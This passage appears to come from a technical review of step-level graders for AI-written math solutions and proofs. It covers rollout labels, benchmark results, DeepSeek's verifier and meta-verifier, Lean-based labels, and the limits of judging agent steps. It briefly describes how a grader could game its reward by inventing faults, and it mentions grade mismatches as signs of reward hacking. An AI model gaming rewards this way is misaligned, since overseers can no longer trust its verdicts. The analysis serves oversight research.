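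The program can use this fraction as the label, or mark the step "correct" if the fraction is high enough. Zheng and colleagues use Math-Shepherd, a dataset and grader from 2024, as their main example of the method.

A rollout label is an outcome label for a single step. Nobody reads the step, so the final answer decides the label, which gives it the same weakness as other outcome labels. In the earlier problem about Tyrion's face masks, once the solver has multiplied six by two because "there are 2 days in a day", almost every continuation will end on 12, the right answer, so the program would label the step "correct".

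On hard problems, rollouts can also make sound steps look wrong. Suppose the program writes eight continuations from each step and marks the step "correct" if at least one succeeds. If the model can finish an easy problem from a sound step 90% of the time, the program will almost never mislabel that step. But if it can finish a hard problem only 5% of the time, there is a $0.95^8$, or about 66%, chance that all eight continuations fail and the program labels a sound step "incorrect".

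Writing more continuations reduces this error but gives wrong steps more chances to lead to the correct answer by luck. It also takes more computation, since a ten-step solution with eight continuations per step requires 80 of them. *R-PRM* (2025), which describes a grader that writes out its reasoning, lists heavy computation, bias and noise as drawbacks of rollout labels.

Zheng and colleagues object that the labels depend on the model that writes the continuations, so they may not suit steps written by a different model. They also point out that models often reach right answers despite errors, especially on hard problems. This makes the labels least reliable on those problems, where a grader has the most to learn.

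Their results are consistent with these objections. The table compares F1 scores on *ProcessBench* for the PRM800K grader, Math-Shepherd's grader, an RLHFlow project grader that roughly follows Math-Shepherd's method, and a grader from the company Skywork.

| Grader | Labels | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRM800K, 7B | Human | 68.2 | 62.6 | 50.7 | 44.3 |
| Math-Shepherd, 7B | Rollout | 47.9 | 29.5 | 24.8 | 23.8 |
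| RLHFlow-Mistral, 8B | Rollout | 50.4 | 33.4 | 13.8 | 15.8 |
| Skywork, 7B | Not described | 70.8 | 53.6 | 22.9 | 21.0 |

The grader trained on human labels scores far higher than both graders trained on rollout labels, but the developers started from different language models, so the labels may not explain the whole gap. Skywork's grader is a closer match to the PRM800K grader because both build on Qwen2.5-Math. It scored slightly higher on school arithmetic and less than half as high on Omni-MATH, but Zheng and colleagues do not describe how Skywork labeled its steps.

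The researchers used GSM8K to choose the score below which a step counts as wrong, and a cutoff that suits arithmetic might be wrong for olympiad problems. When they repeated the test with the best cutoff for each collection, Skywork's score on Omni-MATH rose only from 21.0 to 23.1, so a badly placed cutoff does not explain its decline.

*Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2024) provides further evidence that rollout labels resemble outcome labels. Adding examples labeled by final answer improved a grader trained on PRM800K's human step labels but did not significantly improve one trained on Math-Shepherd's rollout labels, perhaps because those labels already came from final answers. The last step's score was also a poor guide to the whole solution when the grader had trained on human labels, but a much better one when it had trained on Math-Shepherd's, as one would expect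 if rollout labels teach a grader to predict the final answer.

The Qwen team at Alibaba, which built *ProcessBench*, then tried to improve on rollouts without returning to human labels. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) describes how the team combined rollout estimates with verdicts from a language model that reads the steps. That model can flag the two days in Tyrion's day even though every rollout succeeds. *R-PRM* credits the combination with reducing noise but still describes the supply of good step labels as unsolved.

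### Training on easy problems only

*ProcessBench* compares graders whose makers used different models and data. Sun and colleagues ran a more controlled test of whether a grader generalizes to harder problems. They trained both their graders and the models that write the solutions on levels 1 to 3 of MATH's five difficulty levels, then tested them on levels 4 and 5. They used Llemma, a pair of mathematical language models with 7 and 34 billion parameters.

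The researchers chose the final answer with the highest total score from the grader, as DeepMind had done. Graders trained only on easy problems beat simple majority voting, by a larger margin on the harder levels. A 7-billion-parameter grader even improved the results of the 34-billion-parameter model.

The gains were much smaller when the researchers used the grader as a reward in training. They used PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, and varied the questions and rewards. The table shows how the smaller model performed on levels 4 and 5 with a grader trained on human labels from PRM800K.

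| Training | Hard problems solved |
|---|---|
| Imitation of solutions to easy problems | 12.2% |
| Then PPO on easy problems, rewarding right final answers | 14.1% |
| Then PPO on all problems, rewarding right final answers | 10.7% |
| Then PPO on all problems, with step-grader scores and answer checks on the easy ones | 14.9% |

The grader's scores on hard problems apparently worked better as a reward than the true answers to those problems. But the test had only about 262 hard problems, so the step grader's advantage over training on easy problems with an answer key, 14.9% to 14.1%, is about two problems (39 versus 37).

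In other runs, which used labels from Math-Shepherd, training with PPO and the step grader raised accuracy on the hard levels from 14.9% to 16.0%. One version of DPO, a method that trains on pairs of better and worse solutions, lowered it to 10.7%. The experiment gives good evidence that a grader trained on easy problems can choose among solutions to harder ones, but only weak evidence that it can teach a model to solve them.

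Human step labels were not essential for this transfer. Sun and colleagues found that outcome graders performed about as well as step graders, and only slightly worse on the hard levels. Their outcome grader, like DeepMind's, seems to have learned to check steps, since its scores agreed more with the step grader's than with the final-answer labels it was trained on.

Graders trained on a mix of step and outcome labels transferred best in algebra and precalculus, and worst in counting and probability. The wrong answer about colored balls that OpenAI's grader accepted was also a solution to a counting problem. In algebra, each line usually follows from the one before, so a grader can check one against the other. A counting argument can leave out cases without any written line contradicting it. This may be why skill at checking easy counting problems carries over less well to harder ones.

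Sun and colleagues present their method as a way to train systems on problems that people cannot supervise. They tested it by withholding the labels for hard problems that people could judge, many of which OpenAI's annotators had labeled for PRM800K. The grader therefore had to apply familiar checks to harder problems, but it did not have to recognize errors that its annotators would have missed.

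### Code and other subjects

Sun and colleagues repeated their test with programming problems from the APPS collection. They trained an outcome grader on introductory problems and had it choose the best of 16 programs for each harder problem. The table shows the results for the 34-billion-parameter model. The middle column gives the share of problems for which at least one of the 16 programs was correct, which is roughly the most any grader could achieve.

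| Difficulty | A correct program was available | Grader chose a correct program | Share of available successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Introductory | 44.0% | 30.0% | 68% |
| Interview | 18.3% | 10.7% | 58% |
| Competition | 8.0% | 3.0% | 38% |

The last column measures the grader most clearly because it excludes problems where the grader had nothing good to choose. The decline suggests that the grader itself gets worse as problems get harder, although the figure for competition problems is based on three successes out of eight. The result involved no step labels, so it concerns transfer in general rather than human labels.

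Some benchmarks test step graders in more subjects. *Sailing by the Stars* (2025), a survey of reward models, mentions Big-Bench Mistake, which covers logical reasoning, and MR-Ben, which covers mathematics, logic, physics, chemistry, medicine, biology and code. Instead of relying on transfer, a developer can also label steps in each new subject, as Zeng and colleagues did for VersaPRM. They used a language model to label the steps, so their grader depends on how accurately that model labels steps in each field.

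A grader can fail on a new subject for reasons unrelated to difficulty. An algebra grader's training data includes many invalid cancellations but no legal arguments that rely on an overturned case. A lawyer may easily reject a step that cites such a case, but the grader would fail because it lacks the relevant fact, which higher-quality mathematical labels would not supply.

### Solutions by stronger models

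The largest published drop in F1 score is on *Hard2Verify*, the benchmark of stronger models' solutions to recent olympiad problems. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B had the best F1 score of any step grader on *ProcessBench*, at 78.3. Pandit and colleagues gave it the same task, finding the first error, on *Hard2Verify*, and it scored 37.3.

The grader whose performance fell was trained on automatic labels, so the fall does not show that human labels are to blame. Pandit and colleagues trace the grader to *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, in which the Qwen team describes combining rollouts with a model's judgments. The test of 29 models did not include the PRM800K grader from *ProcessBench*, so that grader's score on these solutions is unknown.

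The two benchmarks differ in more than difficulty. About 78% of the solutions in *Hard2Verify* answer open-ended questions, mostly requests for a proof, compared with about 10% in *ProcessBench*. The *Hard2Verify* annotators also required every claim to have enough support. A grader that has learned a looser standard will accept some steps they marked wrong, even if it understands the mathematics.

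The score of 37.3 is based on few solutions. Pandit and colleagues used 100 of their 200 solutions to tune the cutoffs for step graders, and the percentages they report are consistent with a test on the other 100, only 18 of them fully correct. If so, the Qwen grader accepted 10 of the 18 correct solutions and located the first error exactly in 23 of the 82 flawed ones.

The grader's failures are mostly failures to locate the error. It rejected at least one step in 78% of the flawed solutions but correctly identified the first wrong step in only 28%. It also rejected 44% of the correct solutions, so the 78% figure does not show that it recognized most of the flawed ones. Many of its objections to flawed solutions were probably false alarms in solutions that had an error elsewhere.

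When Pandit and colleagues scored every step separately, the grader accepted 90% of the correct steps and 78% of the wrong ones. The 78% may be partly due to a difference in conventions. The annotators marked a step wrong if it depended on an earlier error, even if the step itself was valid. A grader that checks whether each line follows from the one before would accept such a step.

Weaker general language models accepted nearly every step, whether correct or wrong. GPT-4.1 accepted 98% of the correct steps and 86% of the wrong ones, compared with 94% and 21% for GPT-5. Llama-3.3-70B scored 58.0 on *ProcessBench* but 2.5 on *Hard2Verify*, because it found the first error in only 2 of 158 flawed solutions.

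Specialized step graders failed in more varied ways. Skywork's 7-billion-parameter grader accepted 52% of the correct steps and about 75% of the wrong ones, so reversing all its verdicts would have made it more accurate.

In one solution, Gemini 2.5 Pro showed that two expressions were equal at one point, then treated them as equal everywhere. The human annotators objected that equality at one point does not justify this step. Seed-OSS-36B, a fairly strong open model from ByteDance, accepted the step without mentioning the gap.

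More time to reason helped some models considerably. The step-level F1 score of gpt-oss-120B, an open model from OpenAI, rose from 61.5 at its lowest reasoning setting to 74.6 at its highest. Taking a majority vote among up to 16 quick verdicts from a smaller version of the model hardly helped, probably because the verdicts repeated the same mistakes.

GPT-5 was the best at finding the first error, with an F1 score of 69.7. Models that were better at solving difficult problems generally scored higher, so models released since then would probably do better.

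### Is checking easier than solving?

People who hope graders will keep up with harder problems often reason that checking a solution is easier than finding one. Sun and colleagues cite this idea as the intuition behind their method, and Pandit and colleagues tested it by having GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 each check its own solutions. For each problem, they compared the share of steps the model got right with the share it judged the same way as the annotators. The second share was nearly always higher, which they take as grounds for some optimism.

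This is a low baseline, because a model can reach it without checking anything. Suppose a solution has ten steps and seven are correct. A checker that accepts all ten agrees with the annotators on seven, so its agreement rate equals the share of correct steps, 70%. Any checker that catches one real error without rejecting a correct step scores higher. The comparison shows that these models do better than accepting every step, but not that they would catch most errors in solutions they could not have written.

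The advantage of checking over solving may shrink as problems get harder. In the trigonometry example, each step was elementary and the only difficulty was finding the right sequence. But an advanced argument can depend on a theorem whose conditions are hard to verify, in which case a checker needs much of the same knowledge as the solver. The ranking on *Hard2Verify* fits this, since models that could not solve such problems also tended to miss the errors.

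### Problems that annotators cannot judge

To test whether a grader can judge steps more accurately than its annotators, researchers need annotators who misjudge some steps and an independent, reliable source of correct labels. For example, they could ask people with only high-school mathematics to label the steps of olympiad solutions, train a grader on those labels, and compare its judgments with those of specialists. The specialists would also mark the training solutions to show which kinds of error the annotators had missed.

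The key result is the grader's accuracy on the kinds of step that most annotators got wrong. If the grader rejects an invalid use of a theorem that most annotators accepted, it has done more than average out their occasional mistakes. Training another grader on the specialists' labels would show how much of the remaining error comes from the original labels and how much from the model.

None of the experiments on harder problems described above has this design. Sun and colleagues assume good labels on easy problems and use none on hard ones, so their grader never learns from people labeling problems that are too hard for them. The supervisors in OpenAI's weak-to-strong experiments did make mistakes, but they were small models, whose mistakes may differ from human ones. Sun and colleagues also mention *sandwiching*, in which non-experts judge a system's work with help from AI and experts then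 check the result. The experts provide an independent source of truth, but sandwiching tests the help that people receive rather than a grader trained on labels they made without help.

Researchers can use an answer key to measure how often a grader picks a solution with the right final answer, even on problems whose solutions no annotator can follow. OpenAI's exam test could be repeated on such problems without any new step labels. A good score would show that the grader is useful, although it would also get credit for picking solutions that reached the right answer through faulty steps.

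*ProcessBench* leaves out many of the cases that would be most informative. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that some of the contested solutions they discarded may have been too hard for the annotators to judge.

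## Proofs that experts struggle to check

A computer can check every inference in a proof written in a formal language, so these proofs can be labeled correctly without annotators. But people and language models write most proofs in ordinary prose, and experts have to check those by reading them.

### How far experts agree about whole proofs

For *The Open Proof Corpus*, Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues (2025) had 13 judges grade 5,062 proofs by six language models. The problems came from competitions, mostly at high-school level. The judges had competed at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) or reached the last stage of selection for it. A judge marked each proof correct or incorrect and gave a reason. Judges could decline a proof that was too convoluted or outside their expertise, so the corpus, like PRM800K, probably has too few of the hardest cases.

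About 10% of the proofs were each graded by two judges, who agreed on 90.4% of them. Since 43% of all the proofs were correct, two people guessing at that rate would agree about half the time, which puts kappa at roughly 0.8. DeepMind's annotators had a kappa of only 0.34 on arithmetic solutions with correct answers. The difference may be partly because olympiad attempts tend to either succeed or fail clearly. Luong, Hwang and colleagues (2025) note in *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* that most attempts score either 0 to 2 or 5 to 7 points out of 7.

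Dekoninck and colleagues use the agreement rate to estimate how often a single judge is wrong. If judges make mistakes independently with probability $p$, they agree when both are right or both are wrong:

$$(1-p)^2 + p^2 = 0.904$$

This gives an error rate of about 5%, though the true rate is higher if the judges have a shared blind spot.

A coordinator reviewed the disagreements and found that most arose because one judge had overlooked an error, not because the instructions were unclear. At this level, oversights seem to cause more disagreement than differing conventions do.

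Experts agree less when they have to give an exact grade. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) planted errors in correct proofs of six problems from the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad, each meant to lower the grade by a certain number of points. Two annotators then graded the 48 resulting solutions from 0 to 7. They gave the same grade to 58% of the solutions and were within one point of each other on 85%. Their agreement was 0.76 on a version of kappa that penalizes large differences more than small ones. The annotators usually agreed on roughly how good a proof was, but often disagreed on how many points to deduct for a particular error.

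Averages can hide this kind of disagreement. Luong and colleagues built an automatic grader from Gemini 2.5 Pro and gave it a reference solution and marking guidelines for each problem. Across 14 language models, its average grades on 30 hard problems correlated at 0.93 with the experts' averages. On 1,000 individual proofs, where graders had neither the reference nor the guidelines, the best model chose the same category as the experts, out of four, only 54% of the time. Part of that gap comes from the missing guidelines and part from averaging, because errors on individual proofs partly cancel over 30 problems.

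The automatic grader was sometimes too lenient and sometimes too harsh. In one solution, $s$ stood for the sum of four numbers and $P$ for their product. The solver had $2s \ge P$ and $s \ge 4\sqrt[4]{P}$ and concluded that $8\sqrt[4]{P} \ge P$. Both inequalities only give lower bounds on $s$, so they don't show whether $8\sqrt[4]{P}$ or $P$ is larger, but the grader missed the error. Another solver found a new approach but left a condition out of its main lemma. The human expert gave this solution 6 points out of 7 because the omission was easy to fix, while the automatic grader marked the whole solution wrong. *Escaping the Cognitive Well* (2026), a paper on competition mathematics, warns that this grader can be less accurate on AI-written proofs and treats differences between its grades and human ones as possible signs of reward hacking.

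Human grades can still train a good grader. Dekoninck and colleagues trained a model with 8 billion parameters on their corpus, and its agreement with the judges on 292 other proofs rose from 71.3% to 88.1%, using a majority vote of five attempts. Without this training, GPT-5 reached 90.8%, which they describe as human level. A second human judge agrees with the first about as often, so the comparison is fair in that sense. But if each label has a 5% chance of being wrong, even a perfect grader would score about 95%, so this test can measure little further progress.

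### From expert scores to automatic labels

*DeepSeekMath-V2*, by Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) at the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes an attempt to reduce the need for expert readers. The researchers collected 17,503 problems that require proofs and had a language model write and repeatedly revise its proofs. Experts then scored a sample of them. They gave 1 to a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 to one with minor errors or missing details, and 0 to one with a fatal error.

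The researchers trained a grader to list the faults in a proof and then give it a score. If the expert's score was $s$ and the grader's was $s'$, the reward for the score was

$$R_{\text{score}} = 1 - |s' - s|$$

This reward does not depend on the faults the grader listed. A grader could invent a fault in a bad proof, give the proof the right score and receive the full reward. Its verdict, like a lucky step, would be right for the wrong reason.

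Shao and colleagues therefore added a second check. Experts rated the grader's reports on whether the listed faults were real and justified the grader's score, and the researchers trained another model, the *meta-verifier*, on those judgments. They then multiplied the grader's reward by the meta-verifier's rating, so inventing a fault now lowered the reward. The reports' average rating rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the grader's scores stayed equally accurate. But the increase is weak evidence that the reports became more truthful, because the ratings came from the meta-verifier and the researchers had trained the grader to raise them.

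They next trained a model to write proofs that the grader scored highly. As this model improved, its errors became subtler and experts needed longer to find them. The researchers first showed the experts several of the grader's reports on each proof, then automated the labeling:

1. The grader writes several independent reports on the proof.
2. The meta-verifier checks each report of a fault several times, and the report stands if most of the checks confirm it.
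3. If enough of the reports with the lowest score stand, the proof receives that score. If no reported fault stands up, it receives 1. The researchers discard the remaining proofs or send them to experts.

In the last two rounds of training, this procedure replaced human annotation entirely. Shao and colleagues write that its labels "aligned well with expert judgments" in quality checks, but they give no numbers.

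Repetition can make the labels more accurate than a single reading. If one report finds a particular fault with probability $q$, the chance that at least one of $n$ independent reports finds it is

$$1 - (1-q)^n$$

With $q = 0.1$ and 64 reports, the number DeepSeek used for each proof in its final competition runs, the chance is 99.9%. Checking a reported fault is also easier than finding one, so the meta-verifier may confirm a fault that an expert would miss on a single reading. The labels could therefore, in principle, become better than those of the people who gave the first scores.

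Repetition does not remove a blind spot, just as a vote among annotators does not. If $q$ is zero, the procedure gives the flawed proof a score of 1, and the next round of training trains the grader to score such proofs as correct. The reports also come from the same model, so their mistakes are not independent and the real gain is smaller than the formula implies. The meta-verifier learned from experts which faults are real, so it may dismiss a real fault that the experts would also have dismissed.

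Experts who read the final system's best proofs found that it had solved five of the six problems from the 2025 IMO. They gave it 118 points out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates, where the best human score was 90. Every problem it fully solved had a proof that passed all 64 automatic checks. These results are good evidence that automatic labels can help train a strong proof writer on problems that experts can still mark. But the experts' marks cannot show whether the grader had learned to find faults that experts miss.

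The method is also only partly relevant to step grading, because the experts scored whole proofs and the training data has no labels for individual steps. The grader still learns more than it would from a score alone, because the reports name particular faults and the meta-verifier checks whether those faults exist. But the results do not show how often the grader finds the first wrong step.

DeepSeek's marking rules would also need to change for research. A proof that relies on a result from another paper cannot score 1 unless it also proves that result. This rule makes sense in a competition, where citing a strong enough theorem could make a problem trivial, but almost no research paper would meet it.

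### Proofs at research level

In February 2026, eleven mathematicians posted ten questions from their own unpublished research for the *First Proof* project (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, 2026). They already knew the answers but kept them encrypted for a short time, so no AI system could have found them online. Anyone could attempt the questions for a week. The mathematicians then released their own solutions but did not grade the attempts.

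The second round was more formal. *First Proof Second Batch* (2026) reports that the organizers tested four systems: ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and three programs that academic teams built to direct publicly available models. According to *Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026), experts refereed the solutions for both correctness and quality of exposition.

Two or three mathematicians refereed each of the 39 solutions. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) turned these reports into a benchmark for graders. It first excluded all the solutions by one system because that system's proofs contained so many errors, then kept only the solutions on which the referees agreed. The benchmark has 16 proofs with 24 errors in total. The excluded system contributed at most ten solutions, so at least 29 remained, and the referees seem to have disagreed about more than a third of those.

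That is a small sample, and the disagreements could concern minor points, but as in *ProcessBench*, the contested cases have no label.

Experts also make mistakes when they write test problems. In June 2026, the research organization Epoch AI addressed errors in 42% of the problems in FrontierMath, its benchmark of very difficult mathematics. FrontierMath tests final answers, and an error in the answer key can cause a correct answer to be marked wrong, as happened to GPT-5.6-Sol on the physics benchmarks.

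The amount of work to check is also growing. In October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by one of its models, many with formal proofs and some without. If a formal proof compiles, the computer has checked the inferences, and a reader only has to check that the formal statement matches the claim in the manuscript. Manuscripts without a formal proof need someone to referee the argument. If all 722 needed two or three referees each, as the First Proof solutions did, mathematicians would have to write about 1,400 to 2,200 reports.

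### Step labels from a proof checker

Lean is a programming language for writing mathematics, and it includes a program that checks what is written. The writer states a theorem and gives a series of commands that each carry out one step of the proof. If every step follows from the definitions, the assumptions and the earlier steps, the proof compiles. Otherwise, Lean reports an error at the step that fails.

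*LeanPRM* (Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) used Lean to label the steps of proofs written in ordinary prose. A language model, usually Claude Sonnet 5, wrote each sentence of the proof together with the Lean commands for the same step. This avoided translating finished proofs, which takes expert effort and may leave it unclear which formal line belongs to which sentence. The model saw only the theorem and received no feedback from Lean, because it would have used feedback to repair its mistakes, and the researchers wanted to keep those as training examples.

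When a proof failed to compile, a second language model used the error message to classify the failure as a mistake in the mathematics or only in the Lean code. It could try once to repair the code without changing the mathematics. When a proof did compile, the second model checked whether the prose expressed the same argument as the code. The researchers then applied DeepMind's 2022 labeling rule, which counts the first failed step and all later ones as incorrect.

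This produced 152,005 step labels on 10,634 proofs without human annotation. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues then trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to grade the prose without seeing the Lean code. For comparison, they trained another copy on the human labels in PRM800K, using the same method and number of training updates. The table shows the results in percent. Each test has its own measure, so scores are comparable only within a row. PRMBench is another benchmark for step graders. The last column gives the best result among four commercial models that the researchers prompted without further training.

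| Test | Before training | Trained on PRM800K | Trained on Lean labels | Best commercial model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeanPRM-Bench | 48.2 | 60.3 | 74.7 | 80.3 |
| Hard2Verify | 37.1 | 63.1 | 72.8 | 86.0 |
| IMO-GradingBench | 53.8 | 57.0 | 66.4 | 85.4 |
| PRMBench | 42.5 | 43.3 | 47.4 | 48.6 |
| ProcessBench | 74.3 | 83.0 | 74.9 | 84.9 |

The grader trained on Lean labels did better on four of the five tests. LeanPRM-Bench favors it because the researchers made that test the same way as the training data. The results on Hard2Verify and IMO-GradingBench are more convincing because both contain proofs by other models, labeled by human experts.

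It was less useful for choosing a proof. The proof it picked from 16 attempts at an olympiad problem was correct 35.9% of the time, compared with 32.4% for a random choice and 33.2% for the grader trained on PRM800K. The PRM800K grader accepted about 79% of all proofs, although only 30% were correct.

These results don't establish that Lean's labels are better than human ones. PRM800K covers solutions with short final answers, while the Lean data and most of the tests use proofs. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues acknowledge that they did not train a grader on the same proofs with labels from a language model, so they cannot separate the effect of the labels from that of the proofs. But they got useful training data for proofs without paying experts to read them, and they expect stronger proof writers to supply harder examples.

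### Sound steps that Lean rejects

A sound step can fail to compile because the model wrote bad Lean code for it. The model may rewrite an equation in the wrong direction, for example, or use one of Lean's automatic tools for a calculation the tool can't complete. The second model is meant to identify these cases, but it often misclassifies them as mathematical errors.

To measure how often this happened, the researchers had Claude Opus 5 judge a sample of the proofs without seeing the labels. It disputed one of the 52 proofs the method had labeled correct and found no error in 20 of the 47 labeled incorrect. Going by Claude's judgments, Lean's acceptance was much more reliable than its rejection.

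The second model had assigned every failure to one of ten types, and a second check traced the trouble mainly to the four types that concerned the use of Lean. Opus 5 judged 77% to 93% of the sampled rejected steps in those four types to be sound, so the researchers removed all proofs with such failures from the data. They kept the proofs with failures labeled as mathematical errors. However, in each of the two most common types of mathematical error, unjustified assumptions and invalid bounds in inequalities, Opus 5 judged 13 of 30 rejected steps to be sound.

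These two types account for about half of the incorrect proofs that remain. If Opus 5 was right, at least a fifth of the proofs labeled incorrect have a sound step marked as their first error. The labeling rule then marks all the later steps as incorrect too. The rate is uncertain because the samples are small and the judge is itself a language model, but it is too high to ignore.

The false rejections in these labels are probably not random, because some kinds of argument are harder to write in Lean than others. A mathematician can pair off the elements of a set in one sentence, while the formal version has to define the pairs and track which elements remain. A grader could still learn well from labels with random false rejections, but if Lean code for such arguments fails more often, it may learn to distrust sound steps of that kind.

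### A stricter standard than annotators use

The grader trained on PRM800K beat the one trained on Lean labels by 8.1 points on *ProcessBench*. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues suspect that this is because Lean and the *ProcessBench* annotators define an error differently. Lean rejects any step that the proof has not justified, whereas the annotators counted a missing justification as an error only if it affected the validity of the solution. A grader trained on Lean labels should therefore flag an error earlier than the annotators did when a true step has a gap in its argument. In a longer training run, the number of these early flags rose from 158 to 236 and then 379. This fits the explanation, but the training data also changed during the run, and the researchers have not examined whether the flags were reasonable.

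One of their own examples shows how hard it can be to decide where a proof goes wrong. The theorem is that among any 1,985 different whole numbers whose prime factors are all below 26, there are four that multiply to a perfect fourth power. There are nine primes below 26, so each number has one of $2^9 = 512$ patterns of odd and even exponents, and two numbers with the same pattern multiply to a perfect square.

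Step 5 of the proof claims that any $n$ of these numbers contain at least $(n - 512)/2$ separate pairs with matching patterns. As long as more than 512 numbers remain, two of them must match, so the solver sets those two aside and repeats the argument. Lean rejected the formal version, and the researchers agree that the written argument does not justify the count.

However, step 5 seems complete when read as ordinary prose. The problem appears in step 6, which counts the square roots of the products as if every pair had a different one. Two pairs can have the same root, since $1 \times 16$ and $2 \times 8$ both equal $4^2$. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol first objected at step 6, and a careful mathematician might well agree. The test counts both answers as wrong because its label puts the first error at step 5.

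All four commercial models mislabeled the same 26 of the 200 proofs in LeanPRM-Bench, including this one. A version of the LeanPRM grader with more training labeled eight of the 26 exactly as Lean had. It may have caught errors that much stronger models missed, or learned the peculiarities of the labels. Some cases depend only on convention. In one, the proof stops before reaching its conclusion, and the label marks the last line as an error, although that line only defines a symbol. An expert would have to read the 26 proofs to determine why the grader matched the labels, so even a formal checker does not remove the measurement limit.

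### Work that Lean cannot check

Lean checks a formal statement, but someone still has to confirm that the statement expresses the intended claim. In LeanPRM, a language model compares the prose with the code. For a new theorem, a mathematician has to read the definitions closely, because a small change to one can turn a hard problem into an easy one. This is usually much less work than checking a long proof.

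A proof checker such as Lean also doesn't test whether a valid step makes progress or whether a proof is well explained. If a solver adds zero to both sides of an equation twenty times, all twenty steps compile. PRM800K's annotators could mark such steps as neutral because they judged progress as well as correctness, and the referees in First Proof judged exposition.

Some mathematics is hard to formalize for practical reasons. About 98% of the LeanPRM proofs concern theorems from two existing formal collections, mainly algebra, inequalities and number theory. In a field whose basic definitions nobody has formalized, someone has to write them before Lean can check any step. Formal proofs have also been harder for AI systems to produce. When Dekoninck and colleagues compared formal proofs with prose proofs in 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro solved almost 83% of a set of Putnam problems in prose, while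 the best specialized formal model in the comparison solved less than 19% of the wider collection. Another system, which made many attempts, had reached 50%.

Outside mathematics, most claims depend on evidence about the world. Lean could confirm that a diagnosis follows from a list of symptoms and a medical rule, but not that the patient has those symptoms or that the rule is right. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues hope to use other automatic checks in these fields, such as tests for software and simulators for science. Those checks are weaker, because a program can pass every test and still contain a bug, and a simulator can give wrong results if its assumptions are wrong.

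A proof checker also cannot evaluate a decision made under uncertainty, such as which possible cause of a software fault a programmer should investigate first. Someone has to weigh the evidence the programmer had at the time.

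## Long tasks where sound and lucky steps look alike

Suppose a website goes down, and the evidence gives a 60% chance that last night's software update caused the fault and a 10% chance that a full disk did. Each check takes an hour. One AI agent takes the sound step of checking the update first and finds nothing wrong. Another checks the disk first for no particular reason, finds it full and fixes the site. Neither agent wrote anything false, and anyone who compares only the results will prefer the agent that got lucky.

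### Steps whose value depends on later events

A line of a proof is valid or invalid when the solver writes it, and nothing that happens later can change that. An agent's step is often a decision, and its value depends on what might follow. If $h$ is the information the agent has and $a$ is the action it takes, the value of the action is the average result over everything that could happen next:

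$$Q(h, a) = \mathbb{E}[R \mid h, a]$$

Here $R$ is the result, for example 1 for success and 0 for failure, and the average weights events by how likely they were given $h$. A decision is sound if no other available action had a clearly higher value. If success means finding the fault within an hour, checking the update had a value of 0.6 and checking the disk had a value of 0.1. The annotator sees one result for each agent, 0 for the sound step and 1 for the lucky one.

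Rollout labels come from running the agent many times from the same point, which averages out luck in the later steps but not luck about facts that were already fixed. If the agent checks the disk on a hunch and it happens to be full, it will be full in every rerun, so the check succeeds every time and earns a good label. Many real tasks also can't be rerun, because the agent has already sent an email or deleted a file.

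Competent people often disagree about what to do next. When a website goes down, one programmer would look for the cause first, while another would restore yesterday's version at once and look for the cause later. The better choice depends on how much harm another hour offline would do and how much data the restoration would lose. An annotator who would have acted differently from the agent has to decide whether the agent made a mistake or a different but reasonable choice.

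The annotator may also lack information that the agent had. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) describes this problem for agents that search the web. If an agent fails to find a fact, annotators have to visit each website to learn whether the fact was missing or the agent overlooked it, and the page may have changed by then.

One response is to give human and model judges the same information. *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), a test of agents that use software tools, did this with three experts who judged 100 runs. Any disagreement between the experts and the model therefore came from how they judged. But the experts could not catch an error that only further information would have revealed.

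### How little one result reveals

A good result is some evidence that a step was sound, but often weak evidence. Suppose half of an agent's steps are sound, and that success follows 70% of sound steps and 40% of unsound ones. The probability that a step was sound, given that the task succeeded, is

$$P(\text{sound} \mid \text{success}) = \frac{0.5 \times 0.7}{0.5 \times 0.7 + 0.5 \times 0.4} \approx 0.64$$

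Learning that the task succeeded raises the probability that a step was sound only from 50% to 64%, and learning that the task failed lowers it to 33%. An annotator who marked steps by the result alone would be right 65% of the time and would approve 40% of the unsound steps.

The more the result depends on a step, the better it indicates whether that step was sound. The table again assumes that half of the steps are sound.

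| Success after a sound step | Success after an unsound step | Probability the step was sound, after success | Probability the step was sound, after failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 5% | 95% | 5% |
| 70% | 40% | 64% | 33% |
| 52% | 48% | 52% | 48% |

The top row resembles school arithmetic, where a wrong step usually makes the answer wrong. The bottom row is closer to an ordinary step in a long task, where dozens of other steps also affect the result.

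Results are more informative when the same kind of decision recurs, though long tasks are seldom similar enough for this to happen many times. Based on the 70% and 40% figures, if an agent makes decisions the same way in six separate tasks and succeeds in all six, the probability that its way of deciding is sound is about 97%.

### What a right answer shows in mathematics

In mathematics, experts can check the steps separately from the answer, so they can measure how often a right answer comes from correct steps. In *ProcessBench*, Zheng and colleagues found errors in the steps of 3.5% of the solutions with right answers on GSM8K, which tests school arithmetic, and 51.8% on Omni-MATH, which has olympiad problems. A right answer was therefore very good evidence of correct steps on GSM8K, but on Omni-MATH the steps behind it were about as likely to be wrong as right.

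The rate of wrong steps rose with problem difficulty for all the models that wrote the solutions, and no model had a notably higher rate than the others. The rise therefore seems to come more from the problems than from a few error-prone models. But the models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may do better. The rate was only about 16% for the 2026 models in the physics study by Yeadon and colleagues.

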